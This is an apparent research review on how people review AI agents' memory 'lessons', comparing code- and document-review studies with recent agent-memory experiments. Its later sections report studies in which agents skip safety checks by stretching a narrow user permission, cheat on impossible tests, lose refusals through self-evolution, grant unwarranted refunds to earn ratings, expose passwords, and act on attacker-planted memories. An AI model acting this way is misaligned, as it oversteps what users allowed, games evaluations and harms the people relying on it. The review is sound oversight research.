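Surveys can show whether people felt they had read a change properly, which approval records don't. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 others. The first column of figures below gives the share who had each experience in at least half of their reviews. The other two compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding.

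| Experience | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| A change they wanted to review went in without their review | 15% | 19% | 14% |

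All of these increases except the last were statistically significant. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". In the survey, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. This makes it more likely that some of the extra silent approvals at He and colleagues' company came from hurried reading, although the survey had no question directly about silent approvals.

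Only 9% of the people invited took part, and people with complaints about review may have been more willing to answer. The choice of whom to invite could have biased the results in the opposite direction, because Newman and colleagues invited only developers who had posted a comment in the company's code repositories within the previous six weeks, which excluded anyone who approved everything silently. The comparisons with the past also depend on the memories of roughly 240 to 320 people per question.

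More encouragingly for memory review, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as the purpose and design of a change. A reviewer with that habit might check that the security scan takes 40 minutes and also ask whether the company wants small changes to skip it.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second survey, found stricter attitudes. It asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. If part of a change seemed fine but they had no time to verify it, 44% would block an AI-written change until someone settled the question, while 19% would block a human-written one. Only 6% would approve the AI-written change and note the uncertainty. In general, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes.

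*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which evidently draws on the same survey, reports that 78% of respondents have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Respondents also said how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. The figures below show the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
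|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52% | 20% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The questions about AI always came second and asked about extra explanation from a human, so the differences may overstate the effect of AI authorship. The differences between kinds of change matter more for agent memory. A lesson looks like documentation, which two-thirds of respondents would accept from an AI without further explanation. But the scan lesson changes how the agent handles security, and only 5% would accept a security change on those terms. People may therefore review a lesson as lightly as documentation when its effects make a much closer review necessary.

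Busy reviewers may not apply the standards they report in a survey. The strict survey answers are still compatible with the company's records, since reviewers can be harder on AI-written changes than on human-written ones and yet read everything less closely as the volume grows. Evidence from actual decisions is less reassuring than the survey. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written made no clear difference to their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

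### When an AI reviews first

An automatic reviewer might give people more time to read by dealing with simple problems before they start. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, possibly because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. And 46% said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

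Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, examined workload records from 3,937 open-source projects, written mainly in Python. GitHub released an AI reviewer as part of Copilot in February 2025. The researchers followed 689 maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) after they began using it and compared them with 1,902 who did not.

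After adopting the AI reviewer, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests than the comparison group, with about 14% more review comments on each. It is unclear whether the comment count includes Copilot's own comments, so the increase doesn't establish that people read more closely. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Most of the automated accounts were programs that follow fixed rules, not AI agents.

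Maintainers may have turned on the AI reviewer because they expected more work. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by leaving out the first pull request that Copilot reviewed for each person. They measured workload and the time until a change was accepted, but not how many faults anyone found. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that an AI reviewer automatically reduces people's work, but little evidence about whether the work gets better.

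AI review came with less human review per change at He and colleagues' company, but more work for maintainers on GitHub. One likely reason for the difference is that the company let some changes through on automatic approval, while a maintainer on GitHub still made the final decision. An automatic check on agent memory could likewise sort lessons for a person to judge or approve some of them itself. Only automatic approval reliably reduces the number of lessons a person has to decide on.

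### Lessons as a by-product of every task

People submit a pull request because they want the change it contains. An agent's lessons are a by-product of other work, and they keep arriving whether or not anyone has time to read them. If each pull request at He and colleagues' company came from one agent task, and the agents wrote lessons at the rate in IBM's tests, the average developer's agents would produce:

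44.3 tasks a month × 1.97 lessons per task = about 87 lessons a month

At five minutes per lesson, reviewing them would take more than seven hours a month, in addition to the time spent reviewing code. Merging equivalent lessons reduced their number by about a third in IBM's tests, but a pull request that took several agent tasks would increase it. For comparison, the median reviewer at the company commented in about three code reviews a month.

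A user also has less immediate reason to read a lesson closely than a code change. Faulty code may break the product the next day, and automatic tests often flag it sooner. A faulty lesson has no effect until the agent uses it in a later task, and by then the user may not trace the problem back to it. People will therefore probably approve lessons without close reading at least as often as they do code, although this is inferred from their incentives, not measured.

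Silent approval would be even weaker evidence of a lack of close reading in memory review than in code review, because a careful reader who agrees with a lesson on a screen like Augment's has no reason to write anything. The share of lessons that a person edits or discards is slightly better evidence, but someone who approves 98% of lessons may be right to do so if 98% are sound.

Reading time and use of the task record would be better clues to whether a reviewer read closely. A reviewer who approves three lessons in two seconds can't have checked them against anything, unless they had already worked out the answers while watching the task. Planted test lessons, like those suggested for keeping reviewers alert to rare faults, would measure close reading more directly.

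The difference between informed and careless approval matters most when a system learns from past approvals. Memorywire's optional function for skipping review of edits that a reviewer always approves would treat ten unread approvals the same as ten careful ones. It would be safer to count an approval only if the reviewer had opened the task record, and to keep requiring review of any lesson that involves security or payments.

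A team that can't read every lesson could also decide in advance which ones need a person, much as He and colleagues recommend for code. It might leave a lesson about a date format to an automatic test and send anything about payments, access or required checks to someone who knows the rules. The sorting program would have to sort lessons by what they would make the agent do, because one that sorted by topic could easily file the scan lesson under productivity.

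## Reviews of written documents compared with reviews of code

Lessons are prose, but nearly all the evidence so far comes from people reading code. Software teams also review documents, mainly specifications, which state what a program must do, and designs, which describe how it will do it. If people review documents much as they review code, the findings on code are a safer guide to how people review lessons. The most relevant experiments date from the 1990s, and some used documents that contained little prose.

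### Specifications, designs and code at Lucent

The Lucent centre in Nuremberg used the same review procedure for documents and code, so its records allow a fairly direct comparison. Laitenberger and colleagues analysed 340 reviews there.

| | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 145 | 94 | 101 |
| Median size | 24 pages | 22.5 pages | 1,450 lines |
| Median faults found | 12 | 15 | 14 |
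| Median person-hours, including the meeting | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Path coefficient from preparation to faults found | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Total effect of size on faults found | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations, like the earlier path coefficients for code.

Reviewers found about as many faults in a typical specification as in a typical piece of code, and took about as long. Dividing the median number of faults by the median person-hours gives roughly 1.7 faults per person-hour for specifications, 2.5 for designs and 1.8 for code. These rates include only the faults reviewers found, and nobody knew how many they missed.

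Preparation predicted the number of faults more strongly for specifications than for code. The difference remained when the researchers used hours per reviewer instead of total hours (coefficients of 0.70 for specifications and 0.52 for code), and a rough test suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Preparation therefore probably matters at least as much for documents as for code. The coefficients don't show that an extra hour finds more faults in a specification than in code, because they also depend on how much preparation time varied between reviews.

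Reviewers prepared hardly any more for long specifications than for short ones (a coefficient of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for designs). If people review memory edits the same way, a diff with thirty lessons will get little more attention than one with five. The gains from preparation also levelled off for all three kinds of material, so a very long session with one document is probably a poor use of time.

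Reviewers spent more time in meetings, relative to preparation, when they reviewed specifications and designs than when they reviewed code. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that people may have prepared less for documents, or that they needed longer to discuss each fault. The second explanation would make sense if people disagree more about what counts as a fault in a document. Two reviewers could easily disagree, for example, about whether the scan lesson is faulty.

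### Searching for one kind of fault

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta measured fault detection rates with two specifications, one for a water-level monitoring system with 42 known faults and one for a car's cruise control with 26. None of the faults were planted. They compared the results of 18 professional developers at Lucent with those of 48 graduate students from an earlier experiment.

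Participants worked in teams of three. Each person read the specification alone for up to two hours, then the team met to agree on a list of faults. Some teams had only a description of the types of fault, and others also had a checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one type of fault. One person looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

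The table shows the average detection rate for teams, calculated from the results that the paper lists for each inspection.

| | No aid | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37% (13 inspections) | 33% (8 inspections) | 51% (11 inspections) |
| Professionals | 25% (4 inspections) | 16% (4 inspections) | 38% (4 inspections) |

Porter and Votta report a rise with scenarios from 21% to 38% for professionals and from 35% to 51% for students. The lower figure in each pair averages the unaided teams with the checklist teams, which did worse than the unaided teams. Compared with unaided teams alone, scenarios added about 13 or 14 percentage points in both groups.

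The teams that used scenarios found more faults overall than those that used the checklist, even though the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, says the earlier research found that people with scenarios were no worse at finding faults that their scenarios didn't cover.

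These results are weak evidence about prose, because only the overview of each specification was in ordinary language. The rest was in a formal notation based on tables, which is arguably closer to code. The students were taking a course in formal methods, which may be why they found more faults than the professionals did.

Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the experiment with the original researchers' materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They mention that differences in culture and skills made the materials difficult to use, so the method may depend on training. The original result may also have been partly luck. The professional experiment had four inspections per method, few enough that chance could easily have affected the result.

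The findings on checklists are more consistent. In their experiment, Braz and colleagues found no clear benefit from a security checklist for code. They report that both the original research and Lanubile and Visaggio's replication found no significant difference between reading requirements with a checklist and reading them unaided. The professionals in Porter and Votta's study did significantly worse with a checklist.

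Meetings didn't improve detection in either group. Among the professionals, meetings turned up an extra 5.0% of the known faults, but teams failed to record 6.7% that someone had already found alone. People may have forgotten these faults or let colleagues talk them out of reporting them. If two people review a memory edit, the system could therefore hold the edit whenever either objects in writing, without requiring them to meet first.

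### Reading from an assigned viewpoint

Basili and colleagues came closer to testing reviews of prose. They asked developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to review requirements written in English, first in their usual way and then from the viewpoint of a designer, a tester or a user. Those reading as designers sketched a design that would meet the requirements, those reading as testers invented a test for each requirement, and those reading as users wrote a manual. Each task came with questions, such as whether two similar tests would call for contradictory results.

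Twelve developers took part in 1994 and another 14 in 1995. Everyone read four documents with planted faults. Two were about general subjects, a cash machine and a parking garage, and two came from NASA's work on flight software. The researchers combined the faults that individuals reported to calculate what teams of three would have found, although the members never met.

| Documents and year | One person, usual method | One person, assigned viewpoint | Three people combined, usual method | Three people combined, assigned viewpoints |
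|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| NASA, 1994 | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| General, 1995 | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| NASA, 1995 | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

For individuals, only the improvement on the general documents in 1995 was statistically significant. For the combined teams, both 1995 improvements were.

The theory behind the method is that people with different viewpoints find different faults. We can check this roughly by calculating what three people would find together if they noticed faults independently. For the general documents in 1995:

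usual method: 1 − (0.754 × 0.754 × 0.754) = 57%, and the combined teams found 48%

assigned viewpoints: 1 − (0.679 × 0.679 × 0.679) = 69%, and the combined teams found 62%

The team rate rose by 14 points, and the better individual scores alone would have raised it by about 12. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from each person reading better, and the theory seems to explain little of it. On the NASA documents, people reading from the three viewpoints mostly found the same faults.

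Even the improvement for individuals may have come from practice rather than the viewpoints, because everyone used their usual method on the first day and a viewpoint on the second. The study had no comparison group that read without a viewpoint on both days.

The order of the documents also changed between the two days. On the first day, people read a NASA document and then a general one, without viewpoints. On the second day, they used viewpoints and read the general document first. They may therefore have been more tired when they read the general documents without a viewpoint. Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015), a blog post named after the paper, reanalysed the original data. It found that people caught a larger share of the faults in whichever document they read first that day, and that the viewpoints made no noticeable difference.

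The published averages for 1995 are kinder to the method. Suppose that everything new on the second day, including practice and the viewpoint, adds one fixed amount, and reading a document first adds another:

general documents: second-day effect + advantage of coming first = 7.5 points

NASA documents: second-day effect − advantage of coming first = 4.0 points

The second-day effect is then 5.75 points and the advantage of coming first is 1.75 points. This calculation can't separate the effect of the viewpoint from the effect of practice, and the NASA figure is too uncertain for either estimate to be reliable. The evidence for assigned viewpoints is therefore mixed. The evidence that reviewers do better on the first document of the day is also shaky, but it is one of the few signs that they get worse as a day goes on.

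### Shorter documents and more experienced readers

The share of faults that people found in the NASA documents with their usual method rose from 14% in 1994 to 47% in 1995. This was the largest change in the NASA experiment, and it had nothing to do with viewpoints. The researchers had shortened these documents after the 1994 participants complained that 27 pages were too many for one session. They had also added a practice session on a similar document, moved everyone from their own desks to a classroom and corrected some unclear passages.

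The classroom probably explains little of the rise, because people reviewed the general documents there too, and their detection rate with the usual method rose only from 21% to 25%. The shorter documents and the practice session are therefore the most likely causes, although different people took part each year. The result is at least consistent with the finding from code that people catch a larger share of faults when they have less to read. It also suggests giving new reviewers a few practice lessons, including some faulty ones, before they approve real ones.

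Among reviewers assigned a viewpoint, those with more years of experience as a designer, tester or user did not find clearly more faults. Some of the experienced developers didn't really follow the new method, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." This doesn't conflict with the Microsoft finding that people write more useful comments on files they have reviewed before, because a tester with twenty years of experience may still not know how many invoices a particular billing service sends per page.

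A reviewer could easily adapt the tester's task for agent memory by inventing a task where the lesson applies and working out what the agent would do. For the scan lesson, this might be a three-line change to the login page. The agent would run the quick tests and skip the security scan, and many reviewers would see the problem immediately. For the invoice lesson, a customer with 12 invoices would expose the fault, but only if the reviewer knew that the service sends five at a time. Basili and colleagues' results are too mixed to show that this method would raise detection, so it needs its own test.

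### Brain activity during code and prose review

Floyd, Santander and Weimer compared code review with prose review in *Decoding the representation of code in the brain*. They scanned 29 students at the University of Virginia using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen in the brain. In the code task, students had up to 60 seconds to accept or reject a real pull request that changed at most ten lines. In the prose task, they had up to 30 seconds to accept or reject edits to an English paragraph, shown like tracked changes in a word processor.

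The researchers trained a program to tell from a student's brain activity which task the student was doing. It distinguished code review from prose review with 71% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's headline figure of 79% is for distinguishing prose review from a third task, in which students judged whether a statement about some code was true. The program recognised prose review more reliably than code review (88% compared with 58%).

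This shows that the two tasks involve somewhat different brain activity, but not that people are better at finding errors in one than in the other. The tasks also differed in their time limits and in what students saw on the screen, so the program may have told them apart partly by those differences rather than only by the difference between code and English.

The prose task is a poor model for reviewing lessons. Floyd and colleagues took the edits from a writing textbook and a study guide for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, so students were judging grammar and style. Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes. The invoice lesson is in clear, correct English, and someone who reviewed it as a piece of writing would have no reason to reject it.

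### Specifications for people and lessons for models

Of the findings on code review, the importance of time carries over best to documents. At Lucent, preparation time predicted the number of faults found in both code and documents, and the gains levelled off in both. Adding readers also helps with both. In the NASA experiment, three people together found 1.7 to 2.3 times as many faults as one person using the same method. Checklists have done no better with requirements than with code.

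Individual reviewers found between 13% and 51% of the faults in English requirements, depending on the document and the year, and many of the individual rates in the code experiments fall in the same range. We can't tell from these rates whether prose and code are equally hard to review, because nobody planted equivalent faults in both and gave them to the same people.

None of these experiments tested whether people miss more faults in prose when faults are rare, or how often people approve documents without reading them. They also didn't test a short instruction such as "Look for security problems", which had the largest effect on code review. The scenarios were the closest equivalent, but they were long procedures and their benefit did not replicate. Participants spent up to two or three hours on a whole document, whereas code review today covers small changes, as Davila and Nunes describe,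 and a memory edit may be a single sentence.

A specification also has different readers from a lesson. Designers, programmers and testers all work from the specification, and any of them may ask its author about a requirement that makes no sense, so the review is only one of several chances to catch the fault. An agent may start using a lesson in its next task, and it may follow the lesson without asking anyone, even if the lesson conflicts with what the agent finds there.

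The reviewer of a specification is also much like the people who will use it, so a requirement that seems ambiguous to the reviewer will probably seem ambiguous to a programmer too. A reviewer of agent memory has to predict how a language model will respond to a sentence, which is harder, and the reviewer can be wrong even after understanding every word. Most people would read the advice that a lighter "may be necessary" as a mild suggestion that doesn't apply to freezing water, but in the simulated laboratory it still pushed the agent towards heat.

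Lessons are easier to test than specifications, though. A team may need months to build a program from a specification and find out what was wrong with the specification, but it can try out a lesson within minutes. The reviewer could give the agent the task with 12 invoices in a test copy of the billing service and see it return only five. That would expose the fault even to a reviewer who had never heard of the page limit. A trial of the scan lesson would show the agent skipping the scan, but the reviewer would still have to know that the company wants one.

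## What the text of a lesson does not show

A code reviewer reads the text that the computer will run, whereas a lesson is only one of many inputs that affect what a language model does. The model may not follow the lesson, or may apply it to a task that nobody had in mind. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026 that measured how memories change what agents do, the harmful memories were true or looked harmless.

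### Compilers, tests and fixed meanings

Software has usually checked a pull request before a person reviews it. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and automated tests run the new version and compare its results with the expected ones. Each expression in the language also has a defined meaning, so "fewer than 20" means the same thing every time the program runs. Code can still surprise a reviewer because its behaviour depends on data and other code, but a patient reviewer can trace each step.

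Lessons get none of this by default. No compiler will reject the invoice lesson, and a model that reads "the quick tests are enough" has to work out what they are enough for.

A team can build tests for lessons, though. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies each proposed lesson temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it. By default, the system uses 8 tasks in which the lesson should help, 16 in which the agent might misapply it, and 16 that the agent could already do. It keeps a lesson only if the lesson helps with the first group and does almost no harm in the other two.

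In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that helped enough with the target tasks but did too much harm elsewhere. Those 101 failed on an average of 22.8% of the tempting tasks, compared with 1.3% for the lessons it kept. The system used the same scores to select lessons, which partly explains the gap, so the counts are more informative. Lessons that helped but did harm elsewhere were about as common as lessons that helped safely, so success on the target tasks is poor evidence that a lesson is sound.

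In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons with no stated conditions did more harm outside their intended tasks than specific ones did, so the risk was partly visible in the wording.

Sixteen tempting tasks are too few to rule out occasional failures. If a lesson passes all 16, its true failure rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 17%, using a 95% confidence limit:

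1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17

Testing also takes up to 80 runs per lesson (40 tasks, each with and without the lesson), or up to 23,200 runs for the 290 lessons from IBM's tests. That is a lot of computing, but it takes people far less time than reading the lessons would. The harder requirement is a program that determines whether each run went well, including whether the agent ran every required check.

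### True memories in unrelated tasks

A reviewer can judge whether a lesson is true but cannot easily predict where the agent will use it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless facts about a user's private life, then an unrelated professional task. In one example, the memory recorded that the user skims novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The agent could set the data check to "quick" or "comprehensive", and the memory made it more likely to choose "quick".

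The researchers tested eight models on 105 such scenarios. When the memories described a trait such as impatience or thrift, 38% to 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse, depending on the model. With neutral memories of similar length, 5% to 12% did.

Shared wording between a memory and a later task explains part of the effect. When the researchers swapped memories between tasks so that the wording no longer matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. A reviewer approving a memory about novels could hardly guess that its wording would match a setting called "quick" in a tool used months later.

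Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible, so these rates are worst cases, and ordinary use may produce far fewer failures.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, ran the same scenarios through three memory frameworks and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. They call the memories in such cases "truthful but misapplied". Averaged over six models, the failure rate was 39% without memory and 61–76% with it, depending on the memory system. (The paper's introduction gives a baseline of 5.1%, which doesn't match its results table.) With memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate rose from 23% to 77–91%, and GPT-5.1's rose from 29% to 37–49%.

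The frameworks can make the problem worse by removing context. Dabas and colleagues found that the frameworks often stored a preference from private life as a general directive, with nothing to show the model that it applied only to novels or holidays. A reviewer reading the stored version would have the same difficulty.

Dabas and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The memories shifted that activity in the same direction as explicit orders to hurry or save money. When the researchers shifted it the other way, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. A plain statement of fact can therefore work much like an instruction, at least in this model.

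### Lessons that outgrow their source

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the scan lesson. Agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent then wrote a note for its memory. In a new session, the agent faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a payment run, in which asking the user or running a check would have prevented the harm.

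Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in less than 1% of trials. With their own notes, Sonnet took it in 66% to 81% of trials and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The users had only asked not to be interrupted, but the agents also skipped safety checks that would not have interrupted anyone. Notes from coding chores did about as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding.

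One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A reviewer who saw only the note might well approve it, because it reads like an ordinary preference. In the original conversation, the user was talking about a minor clean-up. A language model compared 599 notes with the original instructions on a five-level scale and rated 93% of them as broader, by an average of two levels. A person could make the same comparison if the system showed the conversation beside the note.

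A note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it did. Liang and colleagues conclude that checking the text of notes is not enough. The finding about breadth supports that conclusion only weakly, because nearly all the notes were too broad, leaving few narrow ones for comparison.

The test with full transcripts is more convincing. Some agents received the original conversation in place of the note, so their memory contained only what the user and the agent had said and done. The rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60% for the same two models. The agents themselves applied a limited permission to a new situation it did not cover, and a reviewer checking the transcript for accuracy would have found nothing to correct.

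The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out failures, and most of the models came from one company. The results are still a serious warning about the scan lesson, which explicitly permits the agent to skip a check.

### The same words in a different model

The effect of a lesson depends on the model that reads it, whereas compiled code does the same thing whoever wrote it. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated tests for code that was correct and locked. Updating the tests was the right repair, and the agents often recorded this as a procedure. After ten such sessions, the agents attempted 348 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

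| Model | Cheating without memory | Cheating with its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

Sonnet 4.6 rose by only four percentage points. Each model wrote its own notes, so the differences between models may come partly from what the notes contained and partly from how the models used them. Other notes did affect Fable 5. After it took notes from users who complained that earlier feedback had missed their errors, it said that 54% of sound arguments had flaws, up from no more than 4%.

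When a team changes the model behind its agent, the lessons it has already approved may affect the agent differently. The diff would be empty because the text of the memory would not have changed.

A memory's effect also depends on the words around it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of bad advice on a narrow subject, either risky investments or extreme sports, and then asked it 64 general questions. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the same advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies.

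The difference remained on questions unrelated to money or danger. Asking the model to continue in the style of the investment documents raised the rate from zero to 68%. Several other models showed no difference between the two formats.

Any careful reviewer would have rejected that advice, so this experiment doesn't show that harmless lessons spread in the same way. It is relevant because the program determines how each memory is introduced to the model. If a screen displays only the lesson, without its introduction, the reviewer can't tell whether the model will treat the lesson as background information or as an example to follow. Showing the lesson exactly as the model will receive it would be an easy improvement.

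### Drift through many harmless entries

Reviewers approve edits a few at a time, but agents can change gradually as their memory grows. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B complete three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and store the strategies it learned. The share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The strategies came from normal software work, so a reviewer would probably have had little reason to object to them.

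Telling the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide for itself raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. This is further evidence that the introduction matters, although it recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents that had gathered experience only from harmless tasks. They behaved less safely when they reused that experience in high-stakes tasks. The paper attributes this to the experience's focus on carrying out tasks.

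A single event can sometimes make an agent unsafe. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues tested an agent after every ten rounds of work. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. A few rounds earlier, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. A reviewer could have confirmed that the customer got a refund and was pleased without seeing that the agent would draw this lesson. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, so it shows that such a drop can happen but not how often.

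A rise in unsafe behaviour over time doesn't always come from memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) processed emails from the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. They found that violations accumulated even in an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive. They therefore froze the memory at different sizes and asked the same questions at each size.

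In a simulated medical office and a simulated university registrar's office, memory-related violations usually became more common as the memory grew. The rate reached roughly 30% to 50% in systems that searched widely through old entries, but often stayed at 10% to 20% in one that favoured recent entries. The researchers chose questions that tended to cause violations, so these rates are higher than ordinary questions would produce.

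Their test of coding agents is especially relevant to reviewing diffs. Each agent had a stored note about a routine workflow, such as a health check, and could expose passwords by following the note carelessly. The researchers left the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of harmless conversations between developers and the agent. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords more often as this material grew, and they never flagged the problem. Each combination had only 20 workflows, so the increase across all seven is better evidence than the rate for any one of them.

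The note became more dangerous as the memory grew, even though its wording stayed the same. Reviewing only new edits can't catch this.

Merging lessons can also create faults that none of the originals had. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, two emails promised severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The memory system summarised these as a range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says more generally that maintaining a memory can change who its contents are attributed to and what the agent may use them for. A reviewer needs to see the source of every lesson that went into a merged one.

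### Where lessons are easier to review than code

Lessons do have some advantages over code, because they are short and people who can't program can read them. The head of security may be unable to review the billing software but could see at once that the scan lesson breaks the company's rule. For lessons about finance, law or customer service, the best reviewer may be someone who has never taken part in a code review.

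A system can also attach evidence that the agent checks later. Each entry in Copilot's memory has a subject, a fact, a reason and citations to lines of code. GitHub gives the example of a version number that has to match in three files, with a citation to the relevant line in each. The system instructs the agent to open those lines before using the entry. If the lines contradict the fact or no longer exist, the system encourages the agent to store a corrected version.

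GitHub tested its agents by planting false facts in their memory, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every case, but it doesn't give the number of cases. The faults were also fairly easy to detect, because opening the cited lines was enough to expose them. In a separate comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. This is good evidence that the memory is useful, but it doesn't measure how many faulty entries went undetected.

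Checking citations at the time of use can also catch facts that have gone out of date since approval. This would work well for the date lesson if the citation pointed to the code that reads dates. For the invoice lesson, the result would depend on which line the agent cited. The line that sets the default page size to five would expose the mistake, but a line in the agent's own program that assumes 20 would appear to confirm it. For the scan lesson, the agent could cite a log showing that the scan takes 40 minutes, and the citation would be accurate.

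Another reason for optimism is that some memories have no measurable effect, so missing a fault in them would do little harm. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) stored an agent's reasoning in Git, the version-control system that programmers use, so every change to its memory can be viewed as a diff. They compared this store with three other kinds of memory and with no memory.

A model with 7 billion parameters solved 66.6% of 500 mathematics problems without memory. With worked solutions to other problems in its memory, it solved between 65.8% and 68.2%, depending on which memory store it used, and chance could explain all of these differences. An earlier gain of 15 percentage points on 40 science questions shrank to one point when the researchers repeated the test with 98 questions. Memory helped only when it contained a near-copy of the problem, which raised accuracy by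 12 to 13.5 points.

This result is little guide to the effect of the scan lesson. The models were small, and the test measured whether they could apply a mathematical method from one problem to another, which is difficult, whereas skipping a scan takes no skill. IBM's agents also completed clearly more tasks with lessons than without them, and the agents in the other experiments changed their behaviour a great deal. Some faulty lessons will be harmless, but a reviewer cannot reliably tell which ones from the text.

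### Which faults a reviewer could see

Even an automatic comparison of every stored entry may reveal little until something has gone wrong. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that an attacker had planted through ordinary conversation with an agent. After the agent did something harmful, their program replayed the event, leaving out a different memory each time, and combined the results with a measure of how much each memory contradicted similar ones.

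Removing the most suspicious memories cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero in a question-answering test with GPT-4o. Removing the same number of memories because they contradicted their closest neighbours cut it only to 58%, and with two other models the rate went up. The first method can be used only after someone notices the harm, and it would probably do less well on new tasks, because the researchers measured the attack's success on the same tasks they had used to identify the suspicious memories.

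The table below applies this evidence to the six kinds of faulty lesson. The entries are inferences, since none of these experiments had people look for all six kinds.

| Kind of fault | What would reveal it first | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | The text alone | Little, if the wording itself asks for the harm |
| Changing what the agent aims at | The text alone, if it lowers a standard that the reviewer knows | A true statement that leads the agent to cut corners, which only its later behaviour would reveal |
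| False | The text with its source record, unless the reviewer already knows the fact | A mistake that also appears in the record |
| Too general | The text with its source record | The agent stretching a properly limited lesson, which only its later behaviour would reveal |
| In conflict with another lesson | The text, but only beside the other lesson | Which of the two the agent will follow |
| Out of date | Only later behaviour, or a fresh check of the facts | The whole fault, if the lesson was true at approval |

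For the invoice lesson, even the source record may not be enough, because a reviewer who doesn't know the service could reasonably assume that there were only five invoices. The record is useful if it also includes the total number of invoices or the page limit.

The source record of the scan lesson could make the lesson more persuasive, because it would show a slow scan and a series of small changes that passed the quick tests. Someone who knows the company's rule would need only the lesson's sentence to judge it, so choosing the right reviewer matters more here than providing more evidence.

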